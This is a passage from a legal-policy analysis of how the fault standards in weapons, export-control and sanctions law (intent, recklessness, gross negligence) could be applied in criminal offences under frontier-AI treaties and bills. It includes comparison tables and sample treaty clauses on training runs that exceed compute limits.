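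This defence is unusual because it can excuse a mistake about the law. It is narrower than the willfulness standard in US export law, because a sincere but unreasonable belief would not excuse the accused. The draft therefore requires knowledge of the facts but only something close to negligence about the law. This is a reasonable compromise for an offence as obviously wrong as making nerve agent.

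*CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (OPCW Synthesis, 2001) objects to signs that others wanted to criminalise only the use of biological weapons, and only with "lethal intent". Under that test, someone who released a germ to make soldiers ill for a week would commit no offence. The paper argues for "hostile intent" instead, which matches the purpose test in the chemical and biological weapons conventions. A treaty can set the right level of fault and still miss much of the conduct it was meant to cover if it attaches that fault to the wrong result, such as death.

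The Netherlands presented the draft to an EU working group in January 2002, and later that year the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. States never adopted the draft. The fault clause was probably not the main obstacle, because under the draft countries would also have agreed to try foreigners for using the weapons abroad, a much greater commitment than adding "knowingly" to a statute.

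### A minimum standard for sanctions offences in the EU

EU Directive 2024/1226 binds states more tightly than any of these texts. It entered into force in May 2024 and requires member states to make it a crime to violate or circumvent EU sanctions. The general standard is intent. Article 3(3) adds that trade that violates sanctions must be a crime "also if committed with serious negligence", at least if the goods are on the EU's military or dual-use list. The rule covers imports, exports, sales, transport and related services such as brokering and technical assistance.

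The directive uses minimum harmonisation, in which every state must meet a common standard but may go further. A state may punish simple negligence, or extend the negligence offence to other goods.

Thiodiglycol is on the dual-use list, so every member state bound by the directive must make a trader criminally liable if she ignores obvious signs that her drum does not hold glycerine and sells it to a country under an EU ban. The stainless-steel mixing vessel is not on the list, so a state need not punish her for selling it carelessly, even if the sanctions also ban its sale. The same is true of many ordinary electronic components that Russia uses in drones and missiles.

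The lower standard probably reflects both the purpose of the sanctions and the duties of the exporters. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) describes the purpose of trade sanctions as denying Russia items that it uses in its war or needs for its military systems. A component is just as useful to a missile factory if the exporter sent it by mistake. That is true of any banned item, so it doesn't explain why the rule covers only the two lists. The limit probably exists because companies that deal in the listed goods already have to check them and apply for licences, so a court can fairly expect them to take care. The European Commission originally proposed a serious negligence standard for most of the sanctions offences, including financial ones, but the final text confined it to these goods.

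States had until 20 May 2025 to change their laws, and most missed the deadline. Wahl (2025), in *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive*, reports that the Commission opened proceedings against 18 of them on 24 July. O'Kane (2026), in *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive*, counted nine cases still open in June 2026, although four of the nine states (Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta) had passed a law by then. The closed cases included those against Germany, Cyprus, Portugal, Romania and Croatia. O'Kane's totals do not account for all 18 cases, so the exact number still open is uncertain.

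Austria was among the last EU states to act on the sanctions directive. Its justice ministry prepared a bill in 2025, but the governing coalition could not agree on it. According to News.at's *EU-Sanktionen-Richtlinie verspätet auf Schiene gebracht* (2026), the government introduced a new bill on 11 November 2026, hoping it would take effect on 1 January 2027. If the EU's court finds against Austria, the country could owe a lump sum of €4.5 million plus €8,800 for each day of delay, almost €10 million in all. Model laws and weapons treaties put no comparable pressure on governments.

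The bill would make it a crime to carelessly export listed goods in breach of sanctions, while carelessly helping to make a chemical weapon would still fall outside the main weapons offence. News.at describes the new standard simply as negligence. If that is accurate, Austria would go beyond the directive's minimum of serious negligence, but the news report may well have left out the word "serious".

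National laws will continue to differ even after every state has complied:

- **Small transactions.** States may choose not to criminalise conduct involving less than €10,000, as O'Kane notes.
- **The meaning of serious negligence.** The directive doesn't define it, so a German court will apply the case law on *Leichtfertigkeit* and other courts will use their own concepts.
- **Company fines.** The directive sets the maximum fine for serious offences by reference to either 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million, according to National Law Review's *Lost in Transposition* (2025). Germany chose the fixed sum, while the Austrian bill uses turnover. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €100 million in Austria and €40 million in Germany, but one with a turnover of €100 million would risk only €5 million in Austria.

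It is too early to tell whether the directive has changed how companies behave. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2026 that differences in national enforcement create opportunities for forum shopping, and called this a key risk to the sanctions. Although this appears to be stronger evidence of forum shopping than anything in the proliferation cases, the audit examined enforcement in general rather than fault standards. It also covered February 2022 to the end of 2025, when many states had not yet applied the directive. The auditors also pointed to ambiguous sanctions rules and to differences in administrative capacity, which a common fault standard would not remove.

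### The Afrasiabi ruling

The directive does not define "intentional", but the EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted a similar phrase for the whole Union in *Afrasiabi* (C-72/11). In 2007, a German company managed by Heinz Ulrich Kessel delivered a ceramic sintering furnace to a firm in Tehran, and in March 2008 Kessel sent technicians to install it. German prosecutors alleged that Mohsen Afrasiabi had helped to procure the furnace, and that the Tehran firm planned to use it to make missile parts for an Iranian group under EU sanctions. The furnace never went into operation.

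The sanctions regulation banned making funds or economic resources available to the group, directly or indirectly. It also banned taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect was to circumvent that ban. A court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice what these words meant.

In December 2011 the court ruled that knowledge and intent were separate requirements and that an offender must meet both. She does so if she deliberately seeks to circumvent the ban, or if she is aware that her participation may have that effect and accepts that possibility. The second alternative is essentially the German concept of conditional intent.

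This reading suits the offence because people who circumvent sanctions work through front companies and intermediaries, so a supplier is rarely certain who will benefit. A rule that required certainty would cover very few suppliers. The regulation set a lower standard for the ban itself, exempting a person from liability only if she did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that she was infringing the ban. An exporter could therefore be liable for carelessly supplying a sanctioned group, but not for carelessly helping someone to circumvent the ban.

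The ruling mattered most in countries where "knowingly" normally means more than suspicion. An English or Irish lawyer reading only the regulation would probably have told a client that an unconfirmed suspicion did not amount to knowing and intentional participation. That advice was wrong in every member state after the 2011 ruling. In 2024 the EU wrote the court's test into its sanctions on Russia, so readers can now find it there without knowing the case.

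Judges at the ICC eventually reached the opposite conclusion about "intent and knowledge" in the Rome Statute. In the *Lubanga* case in 2007, a pre-trial chamber accepted that Article 30 covered conditional intent. Another chamber rejected this in *Bemba* in 2009, because the article requires awareness that a consequence "will" occur, not that it may. Later judges have generally agreed with *Bemba*. The two courts were interpreting different texts, and only the Rome Statute contained a definition. Still, drafters who put "knowingly and intentionally" into an international agreement without defining it cannot predict which meaning a court will choose.

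Courts can harmonise fault standards this way only when states share both a text and a court to interpret it. German judges could refer their question to the court in Luxembourg, but a judge trying a chemical weapons case in Singapore or Canada has no international court to ask. The *Afrasiabi* ruling also came more than four years after the furnace left Germany, and it settled the meaning of one phrase in sanctions law.

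### A common floor or a uniform rule

Bauer argued in her 2013 study that uniform penalties for export offences are not feasible and perhaps not desirable. The national laws already described support her view. A ten-year maximum means little by itself when British courts give suspended sentences under it, and German courts cannot convict a company at all. Penalties can be inconsistent even within one country. The *Commentary* notes that New Zealand law set a maximum of ten years for biological weapons offences and life for similar chemical weapons offences. A country that adopted an international penalty scale for exports might punish a licensing breach more severely than a violent crime.

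A common minimum standard of fault requires less of states. It determines whether people who acted carelessly or despite suspicions can be convicted, and leaves their sentences to each country. Germany could imprison a grossly negligent exporter for three years and another state could fine her, and both would meet the same standard. The EU's experience suggests this is politically possible, since even Austria has agreed to punish carelessness for a limited group of goods.

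A good objection to this reply is that fault standards are harder to change than maximum sentences. A legislature can change a maximum sentence by replacing a number, but fault standards belong to the general part of a country's criminal law and are sometimes tied to its constitution. Canada's constitution does not allow imprisonment for absolute liability, and many civil-law countries treat punishment without personal blame as illegitimate. Some legal systems have no settled concept of serious negligence. A minimum standard of strict criminal liability would therefore fail in many countries. A minimum of intent or knowledge would be easy to accept but would change little, because nearly every state already meets it for weapons offences. Serious negligence lies between the two, but the EU needed a narrow list of goods, a deadline and the threat of fines to establish even that standard.

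The main practical gain would be easier extradition. Once Austria and Germany both punish serious negligence in sanctions cases, neither has to refuse the other's request because its own law requires intent. The penalties have to be high enough to qualify for extradition, but they do not have to be the same.

A floor sets the least that states must punish, but it does not stop them from punishing less serious fault as well. If Switzerland and Germany both accepted serious negligence as the minimum, a supplier who skipped one routine check could still be guilty of a crime in Switzerland but not in Germany. Only a ceiling, meaning a promise not to punish anything less than serious negligence, would give her the same protection in both countries. None of the instruments described here contains one. To accept a ceiling, states that already punish simple negligence would have to repeal an offence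 that they may regard as their best protection against careless suppliers.

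## Where frontier AI proposals and laws stand on fault

No agreement limiting frontier AI is in force, and campaigners' published drafts barely cover what an offender must have known or intended. Lawmakers have gone a little further. As of December 2026, one American bill would imprison people for recklessness, the EU can fine AI developers for negligence, and California and New York rely on civil penalties.

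### Two draft treaties

The two fullest drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Under both, governments would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version led by the United States and China.

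Both would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover work that commercial developers already do.

No article of the book's draft sets a mental state for offenders, and Scher and colleagues don't mention one when they describe their limits. Article IV of the book's draft requires states to prohibit training runs above the limit but doesn't mention penalties. Article IX does require penalties, but only for restricted research, such as work on more efficient training methods. Taken literally, the draft would require a state to punish a scientist who invents a better way to train models, but not a company that trains a model above the limit. This is probably an oversight. The Chemical Weapons Convention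 at least requires penal legislation for everything it prohibits.

The book's draft does touch on fault in a few places. States must set up a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries", which suggests that a researcher who stumbles on a forbidden method and reports it should not be punished. A footnote raises the possibility of a crime against humanity for a researcher who "deliberately seeks" to develop superintelligence. Most violations would probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Under the draft's own definitions, a developer could exceed the limit by mistake in several ways:

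- **Counting too little.** A "training run" includes large-scale searches for good settings if they update the model, so a developer who counts only the final run may undercount.
- **Using an old model.** Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has a limit of 10^23. A developer who spends 3 × 10^23 on an old open model is at three times the limit but may think she is well below it.
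- **Missing a change.** The head of the treaty's agency can change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk.
- **Misreading silence.** For runs that need approval, thirty days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer. A developer who overlooks the notice will start a run that she wrongly believes is authorised.

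All four developers would be guilty under strict liability, but none would be guilty under the American willfulness standard for exports if each honestly believed her run was legal. Under a negligence standard, the court would have to decide how carefully a developer should count operations and read the agency's notices, with no established practice to guide it.

Governments have so far proposed something much looser. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries could agree to such principles without creating any criminal offence, so fault may not come up in the talks.

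### Presuming what a developer wanted

Under Article II of the book's draft, a training run that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption makes sense in disputes between states, because Article XII lets a state sabotage or attack AI hardware as a last resort, given credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence. Without the presumption, a government caught operating a secret cluster could claim to be building a translation system, and it might be impossible to disprove the claim in time.

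In a criminal statute, the same sentence could convict a developer that never aimed at superintelligence. Suppose a country makes it a serious crime to train a model with the aim of creating superintelligence, and a start-up there miscounts and trains a weather model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Once the prosecutor proves that the run took place, exceeded the limit and was unauthorised, the court must find that the start-up was aiming at superintelligence, even if nobody disputes that it wanted better rain forecasts. The offence would nominally require intent but operate as strict liability. It would also be harsher than the reverse burden in the UK Chemical Weapons Act, which lets the accused prove her ignorance.

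Many courts would refuse to apply such a rule. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, and the jurors might have thought they had to apply that presumption. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule that treated a person caught with illegal drugs as a trafficker unless he proved otherwise. The court reasoned that having a small amount does not make it likely that someone meant to sell it.

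A run 10% over the limit is similarly weak evidence of a plan to build superintelligence. A hidden run at a hundred times the limit would be much stronger evidence, but then a court would not need the presumption. It could infer the aim from the facts, as Dutch judges did with van Anraat's sales to Iraq.

The EU's AI Act uses a milder version of the technique. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings additional safety duties. The presumption concerns the model, not the developer's aims, and the developer can argue against the classification.

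### One bill with prison sentences

Existing AI laws contain very little criminal law. The table compares the fault standards in one bill and three laws.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Fault standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill | Intent or recklessness for criminal penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | None stated for most duties; honest and reasonable misstatements are exempt | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
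| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Law | Intent or negligence | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Generative AI measures (China) | Law | None stated; general law usually excuses a company that proves it was not at fault | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the criminal penalties in the bill itself extend to reckless violations. The summary does not name a mental state, but it applies the penalties to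 anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and a lawyer might read "attempts" as requiring intent.

How strict the recklessness standard is depends on what the developer must be reckless about. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A developer would be reckless if she went ahead despite being aware of an unjustified risk that her model has this capacity. The sponsors announced in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so few developers could now plausibly deny knowing about the risk.

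Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the models that leading companies are developing today. The sponsors' own words support this conclusion. The recklessness standard makes the bill's broad definition riskier for developers, because uncertainty about whether a model accelerates research "greatly" counts against them. If the bill required knowledge, a developer could at least argue that she did not know.

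The bill would therefore require less fault for possessing a forbidden AI system than US law requires for possessing a chemical weapon. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal offence with that maximum, section 832 of Title 18, covers those who willfully take part in, or knowingly support, a weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, but the AI bill does not use the same fault standard.

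### Regulators, fines and civil liability

Three more cautious American proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the regulator's powers under each proposal. Those powers determine which kinds of violation the fault standard would have to cover.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The basic violation would be releasing a model without approval, which closely resembles exporting without a licence. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so there is less for a developer to violate. The July version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. A risk could meet that definition even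 if the developer had not foreseen it, so the test was objective, much like "reason to suspect" in British weapons law.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a developer could not escape liability by showing that she never wanted the harm. The word "unintended" does not settle whether she could escape it by showing that she took every reasonable precaution.

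The SAFE draft would also let the regulator require a company to specify limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on the inputs to their development, and to keep to them. A company that had written its own limit would struggle to claim it did not know of it, which might justify a stricter fault standard. The same reasoning may justify the heavier British penalty for breaking an export licence condition.

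An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day a violation continues, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A court could not go below that minimum for an honest mistake. A developer who failed to notice a violation for thirty days would owe at least $30 million, the same minimum as one who deliberately ignored it for that long.

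American export law already applies to frontier models. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. If a company defied an order of this kind under the Export Control Reform Act, a prosecutor would have to prove willfulness, but the order would be good evidence of it, much like the licence refusals in the export cases.

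State laws are milder. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through the $1 million penalty, TensorFeed reports. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither California's law nor New York's imposes prison for breaking its safety rules. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but carelessly described a dangerous model as safe would therefore not be exempt.

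The EU's AI Act is the clearest on fault. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that "intentionally or negligently" break the rules or withhold information. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar requirement to mean that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. Senior management need not have known. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, a company could not rely on the defence that worked for the managers in the Castle case, where one person knew about the refusal and another made the sale.

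China's 2023 measures on generative AI services do not set a fault standard. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, a company can avoid a penalty by proving it was not at fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. This reverse burden probably gives a careful company a better chance than strict liability would. Serious cases can lead to prosecution under the Criminal Law, which requires intent by default.

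Most of these texts would do little to help a state extradite an AI developer. California's civil penalties and the EU's fines would not meet the usual penalty threshold for extradition. Under a treaty that relied on existing AI laws, investigators would face the lack of a relevant offence, as they did in Malaysia and Dubai, before any court considered fault.

### Three legal responses to diverted chips

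Countries have responded to the smuggling of AI chips with different laws. American rules restrict the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Some traders have bought the chips for a permitted destination, often in South-East Asia, and allegedly sent them on to China.

| Country | Charge or rule | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US | Unlicensed export; smuggling | Willfulness for the export offence; knowledge or fraud for smuggling |
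| Singapore | Fraud on the company that sold the servers | Dishonesty or an intent to defraud |
| Malaysia | Duty to notify the authorities before exporting, under the catch-all rule | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of misuse |

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over chips allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The charges included conspiring to violate export law, smuggling and money laundering. In February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's government maintains that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export rules, but it can prosecute fraud without relying on those rules because the offence is lying to the supplier. The maximum sentence for the fraud is 20 years,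 the same as for a willful American export offence.

Malaysia also investigated, but its most visible response was to require permits, starting in July 2025, for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. It used the catch-all provision of its Strategic Trade Act, which requires a person to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item if she knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse it.

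Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys a rack of servers, truthfully names her Malaysian customer as the final user, and fails to notice that the customer has no data centre. If the servers then reach China, she has not committed fraud in Singapore, because she did not lie, and she has not willfully broken American law. The Malaysian rule might cover her if she exported the servers from Malaysia and the facts gave her grounds for suspicion. If she had lied, prosecutors in all three countries could probably have charged her.

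Fraud charges also help with extradition because nearly every country punishes lying for gain, and the Canadian court relied on this in Meng Wanzhou's case. Prosecutors could use the same approach against a developer who lied to a cloud company about a training run, but not against one who simply trained too large a model on her own computers.

The hardest question in these cases is how much a supplier must find out. At congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". That was a political accusation. An American criminal court would not treat poor checks on a customer as willful blindness, even if many chips were diverted.

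### Where a training run takes place

In the weapons cases, traffickers chose locations for their missing laws, good ports and trusted partners. An AI developer faces different choices, because the chips, the staff and the person who starts the training run can all be in different countries.

Chips are the hardest part of frontier AI development to hide. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because this development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The book's draft would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. At the chip speed given in the draft, a cluster of that size running at full speed would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the main limit of 10^24. A developer who wants to break the main limit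 quickly therefore needs a large site. Only some countries have one, and a lenient fault standard does not help her in a country without enough chips or electricity.

But she does not have to live near the site, because she can rent computing power in one country from an office in another. She can also switch providers without shipping anything. The host country can shut down the machines, but it needs an extradition to try her, and dual criminality then depends on the law where she is. The cloud company is easier to reach, although it may know little about what its customer is doing. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that they may need a licence to provide computing power for AI training if they know the model will serve certain weapons or military-intelligence purposes for customers in China and some other countries. Like other catch-all rules based on knowledge, this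 one gives providers a reason not to ask what their customers are doing.

Skilled staff are few and can move easily. If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing power to develop a frontier model. Its draft would let the treaty's agency monitor where some former researchers live and work. A state could also apply its law to its nationals abroad, as Germany and Switzerland do for weapons, but that would not cover a foreign researcher who leaves the country and gives up her residence.

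Splitting a run across borders creates the most direct problem of fault. Suppose a company divides a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP equally between data centres in three countries, so that each centre performs 4 × 10^23, well below the limit. If each country counts only the operations on its own territory, nobody has broken any law. If the limit applies to the whole run, the person who planned it has knowingly broken the limit, but whether the three site managers are liable depends on each country's fault standard.

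| Fault standard at the site | Manager never asked about other sites | Manager suspected a larger run and went ahead | Manager had seen the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless deliberately blind | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified | Guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty if a careful manager would have asked | Guilty if a careful manager would have refused | Guilty |

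The book's draft addresses part of this. It defines a cluster to include chips networked to perform workloads together, even if they are far apart, and it restricts research into distributed training, but neither rule determines what a site manager must know.

A company could exploit these differences without moving its chips. It could employ the people who approve and supervise training in a country that punishes only intentional violations, and tell each site manager only what the job requires. This would help a developer that mainly fears an honest miscount, but not one that knowingly breaks the limit.

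There is no direct evidence that any AI company has chosen a country for this reason. Electricity, chips, tax and staff preferences probably matter much more to where a data centre is built. Countries outside an agreement would also be more attractive than lenient members, since they would have no offence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China stopped without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The book's draft would generally deny AI chips to countries that did not join. If that worked, companies could choose only between member states, and differences in their fault standards would matter more than they did to the Khan network.

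## Drafting the fault clause of a frontier AI agreement

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer plans to stay just below the limit. Her model will have 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and she expects to train it on 5 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text a model learns from). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so she estimates 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. But she has left out a second pass over part of the data. The model processes 7.2 trillion tokens, and the run takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 30% over the limit.

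A small company could make this mistake. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, about 250 Nvidia H100 chips could finish the run in 60 days. At a constant pace, the token count would pass the planned 5 trillion on day 42, and the run would cross the limit on day 47. Anyone who compared the count with the plan between those two days could have stopped the run in time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which only four name a limit. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. This example uses the lowest. The three higher limits would allow this run, but a developer with a larger model could make the same mistake under any of them.

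### One run under five laws

The verdicts in the table are for a case where the state has copied an existing offence, replacing the weapon or the goods with a training run above the limit, and one person planned and ran the training. No court has tried such a case, so they are predictions from the wording of the statutes.

| Law the state copied | Nobody noticed | She suspected and carried on | She knew and carried on |
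|---|---|---|---|
| US, chemical weapons | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she deliberately avoided checking | Guilty; any number of years |
| UK, chemical weapons | Unclear for training; guilty of possessing the model if she had reason to suspect | Unclear for training; guilty of possession unless she promptly told the authorities | Guilty of training, even if she reported it; up to life |
| Germany, chemical weapons | Guilty if careless; up to 3 years | Guilty; 2 to 15 years if she accepted the risk, otherwise up to 3 | Guilty; 2 to 15 years |
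| Switzerland, chemical weapons | Guilty if careless; up to 1 year | Guilty; up to 10 years if she accepted the risk, otherwise up to 1 if careless | Guilty; up to 10 years |
| UK, no-fault export offence | Guilty; fine | Guilty; fine | Guilty; fine, or prison if she meant to evade the limit |

The developer who knew would be guilty under all five laws. The laws differ on the other two developers, and Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* gives the strangest results. Its defences of ignorance and prompt reporting do not cover production, and training a model is a kind of production. A state that copied the relevant section unchanged would therefore offer neither defence to the main offence.

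In a company, a manager may approve the run while an engineer watches the token count. If the engineer suspects something and keeps quiet, the manager may still be in the first column. Because the engineer only helped with the run, under the German model she is guilty of a negligence offence only if she was grossly careless.

A drafter can deal with these differences in four main ways. The sample wordings below are illustrations and do not come from any existing draft.

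### Leaving the standard out

> Each Party shall prohibit training runs above the limit and shall enact penal legislation to enforce the prohibition.

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach, and all five laws in the table would comply with it. A careless developer wanted in a state with the German law could live safely in a state with the American law, because that state would normally refuse to extradite her. Even a developer who suspected the truth might be safe there.

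Common-law lawyers would probably object that judges would have to decide, after the event, whether a crime with a long prison sentence requires a guilty mind. Civil-law lawyers have codes that supply a requirement of intent, so they would more likely complain that other states will ask their countries to extradite people whose conduct is lawful at home. Each parliament can address the first objection by writing a clear statute, and each court can address the second by refusing such requests, but then the agreement has done nothing to bring the laws together.

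Constitutional lawyers would object least to an agreement that is silent on fault, since each state could fit the offence to its own constitution. If a parliament chose strict liability with prison, that country's courts could strike the law down. Leaving fault out would also make the agreement quicker to negotiate, which could matter if governments want one within months.

### One standard for every state

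> Each Party shall make it a criminal offence to knowingly conduct a training run above the limit, and shall not punish as a crime a run conducted without that knowledge.

The second half of the clause sets a ceiling, which would protect the developer in every member state if nobody noticed the mistake. Extradition would be simplest under this clause because all members would have the same offence. Results would still differ from state to state for a developer who suspected the mistake, because courts disagree about whether suspicion can count as knowledge.

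Each legal tradition would have to give something up:

- **Common-law states** would lose minor criminal offences that require no fault. They could replace them with civil penalties, which the clause allows.
- **Civil-law states** such as Germany and Switzerland would have to treat AI more leniently than chemical weapons, for which they punish negligence. The reply is that training a model below the limit is an ordinary business, so a miscount is more like an export error than like making nerve agent.
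- **Constitutional lawyers** may object that a parliament should not promise to leave dangerous carelessness unpunished. German constitutional law, for example, recognises a duty to protect life. But it usually leaves the legislature to choose the means, and fines or an order to stop the run may be enough.

A more serious weakness of the clause is that a criminal law limited to knowing violations does not cover accidents, and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. Such a law also gives developers a reason not to count too carefully.

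### A floor of intent

> Each Party shall make it a criminal offence, at least when committed intentionally, to conduct a training run above the limit.

The words "at least" also allow a state to punish less serious fault. A developer who acted knowingly would be guilty in every member state, and any member could extradite her to any other if the penalties were high enough. Including the standard in the agreement would not make a careless developer any easier to extradite.

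A common-law prosecutor might object that the developer intended to train a good model and did not care whether it exceeded the limit. A definition of intent that includes knowing the result would solve this. Civil-law governments may say that the clause adds nothing because their codes already require intent, but it would still oblige every member to have an offence.

The most likely constitutional objection is to the compute limit. Scher and colleagues would allow emergency changes to the limit with immediate effect. If it fell to 8 × 10^23 FLOP during a lawful run planned at 9 × 10^23, continuing the run could immediately become a crime. Many constitutions forbid punishment under a rule that was not law when the person acted, and some require the legislature to define the crime.

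The agreement could avoid this problem by basing the offence on the limit published in national law when the run began. The authority could enforce an emergency change by ordering the developer to pause, and disobeying the order would be a separate offence. The order would also help prove the developer's knowledge, as refused licences did in the export cases.

### Adding gross negligence for the largest runs

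> Each Party shall make it a criminal offence:
> (a) to intentionally conduct a training run that breaches this Agreement, including by failing to report it; and
> (b) to conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP through gross negligence.
> Each offence shall carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the reporting duty starts at 10^22 FLOP. This clause would not require criminal charges against a laboratory that carelessly forgot to report a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Part (b) applies only above the main limit, so it could cover the developer in the example.

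The negligence offence covers only people who already have a duty to check, as in the EU's sanctions directive. Under the same draft, a developer planning a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP must give the authority her code, her data and an estimate of the total operations before she starts.

Whether she was grossly negligent depends on the details. If a second person had checked her estimate and also missed the extra pass, a court would probably find ordinary negligence at most. If the company had switched off an alert because it kept interrupting work, gross negligence would be much easier to prove. The agreement could make this more predictable by listing the checks it expects:

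1. A second person recalculates the estimate before the run.
2. The software stops the run when it reaches the approved number of tokens.
3. Someone compares the running total with the estimate every day and keeps a record.

In the example, an automatic stop at 5.5 trillion tokens would have ended the run at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit.

Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, propose something similar for biological laboratories. They consider intent practically impossible to prove, so they would judge a facility by its technical risk, management oversight, signs of negligence and transparency. Inspectors would score each factor and average the scores to place the facility in one of four tiers.

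The framework assumes that missing safeguards can imply intent. This is a sensible way to decide which laboratories need investigation, but a criminal court should not use it to prove intent, because a badly run laboratory may have no hostile purpose. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety and security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations. Under an AI agreement, missing checks should therefore count as evidence of negligence, and prosecutors should need something more to prove intent.

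The clause would still not cover ordinary carelessness, which Germany and Switzerland could punish and other members could ignore. Extradition for gross negligence would become possible between all members, because it would be an offence in each of them and the one-year maximum sentence would meet the usual threshold for extradition.

The likely objections to a minimum standard of gross negligence are stronger than those to a minimum standard of intent. English lawyers know gross negligence mainly from manslaughter, where the jury must decide whether the conduct was bad enough to be criminal. That test is nearly circular, and the best reply to this objection is the list of expected checks.

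Civil-law lawyers may worry that a gross negligence standard would punish scientists who acted in good faith. The Bundesrat replied in 1990 that gross negligence is already a narrow standard. That reply is more convincing for AI training than it was for weapons research, because a developer can see that a planned training run is close to a published threshold, while a scientist may not realise that a technique could help a foreign weapons programme.

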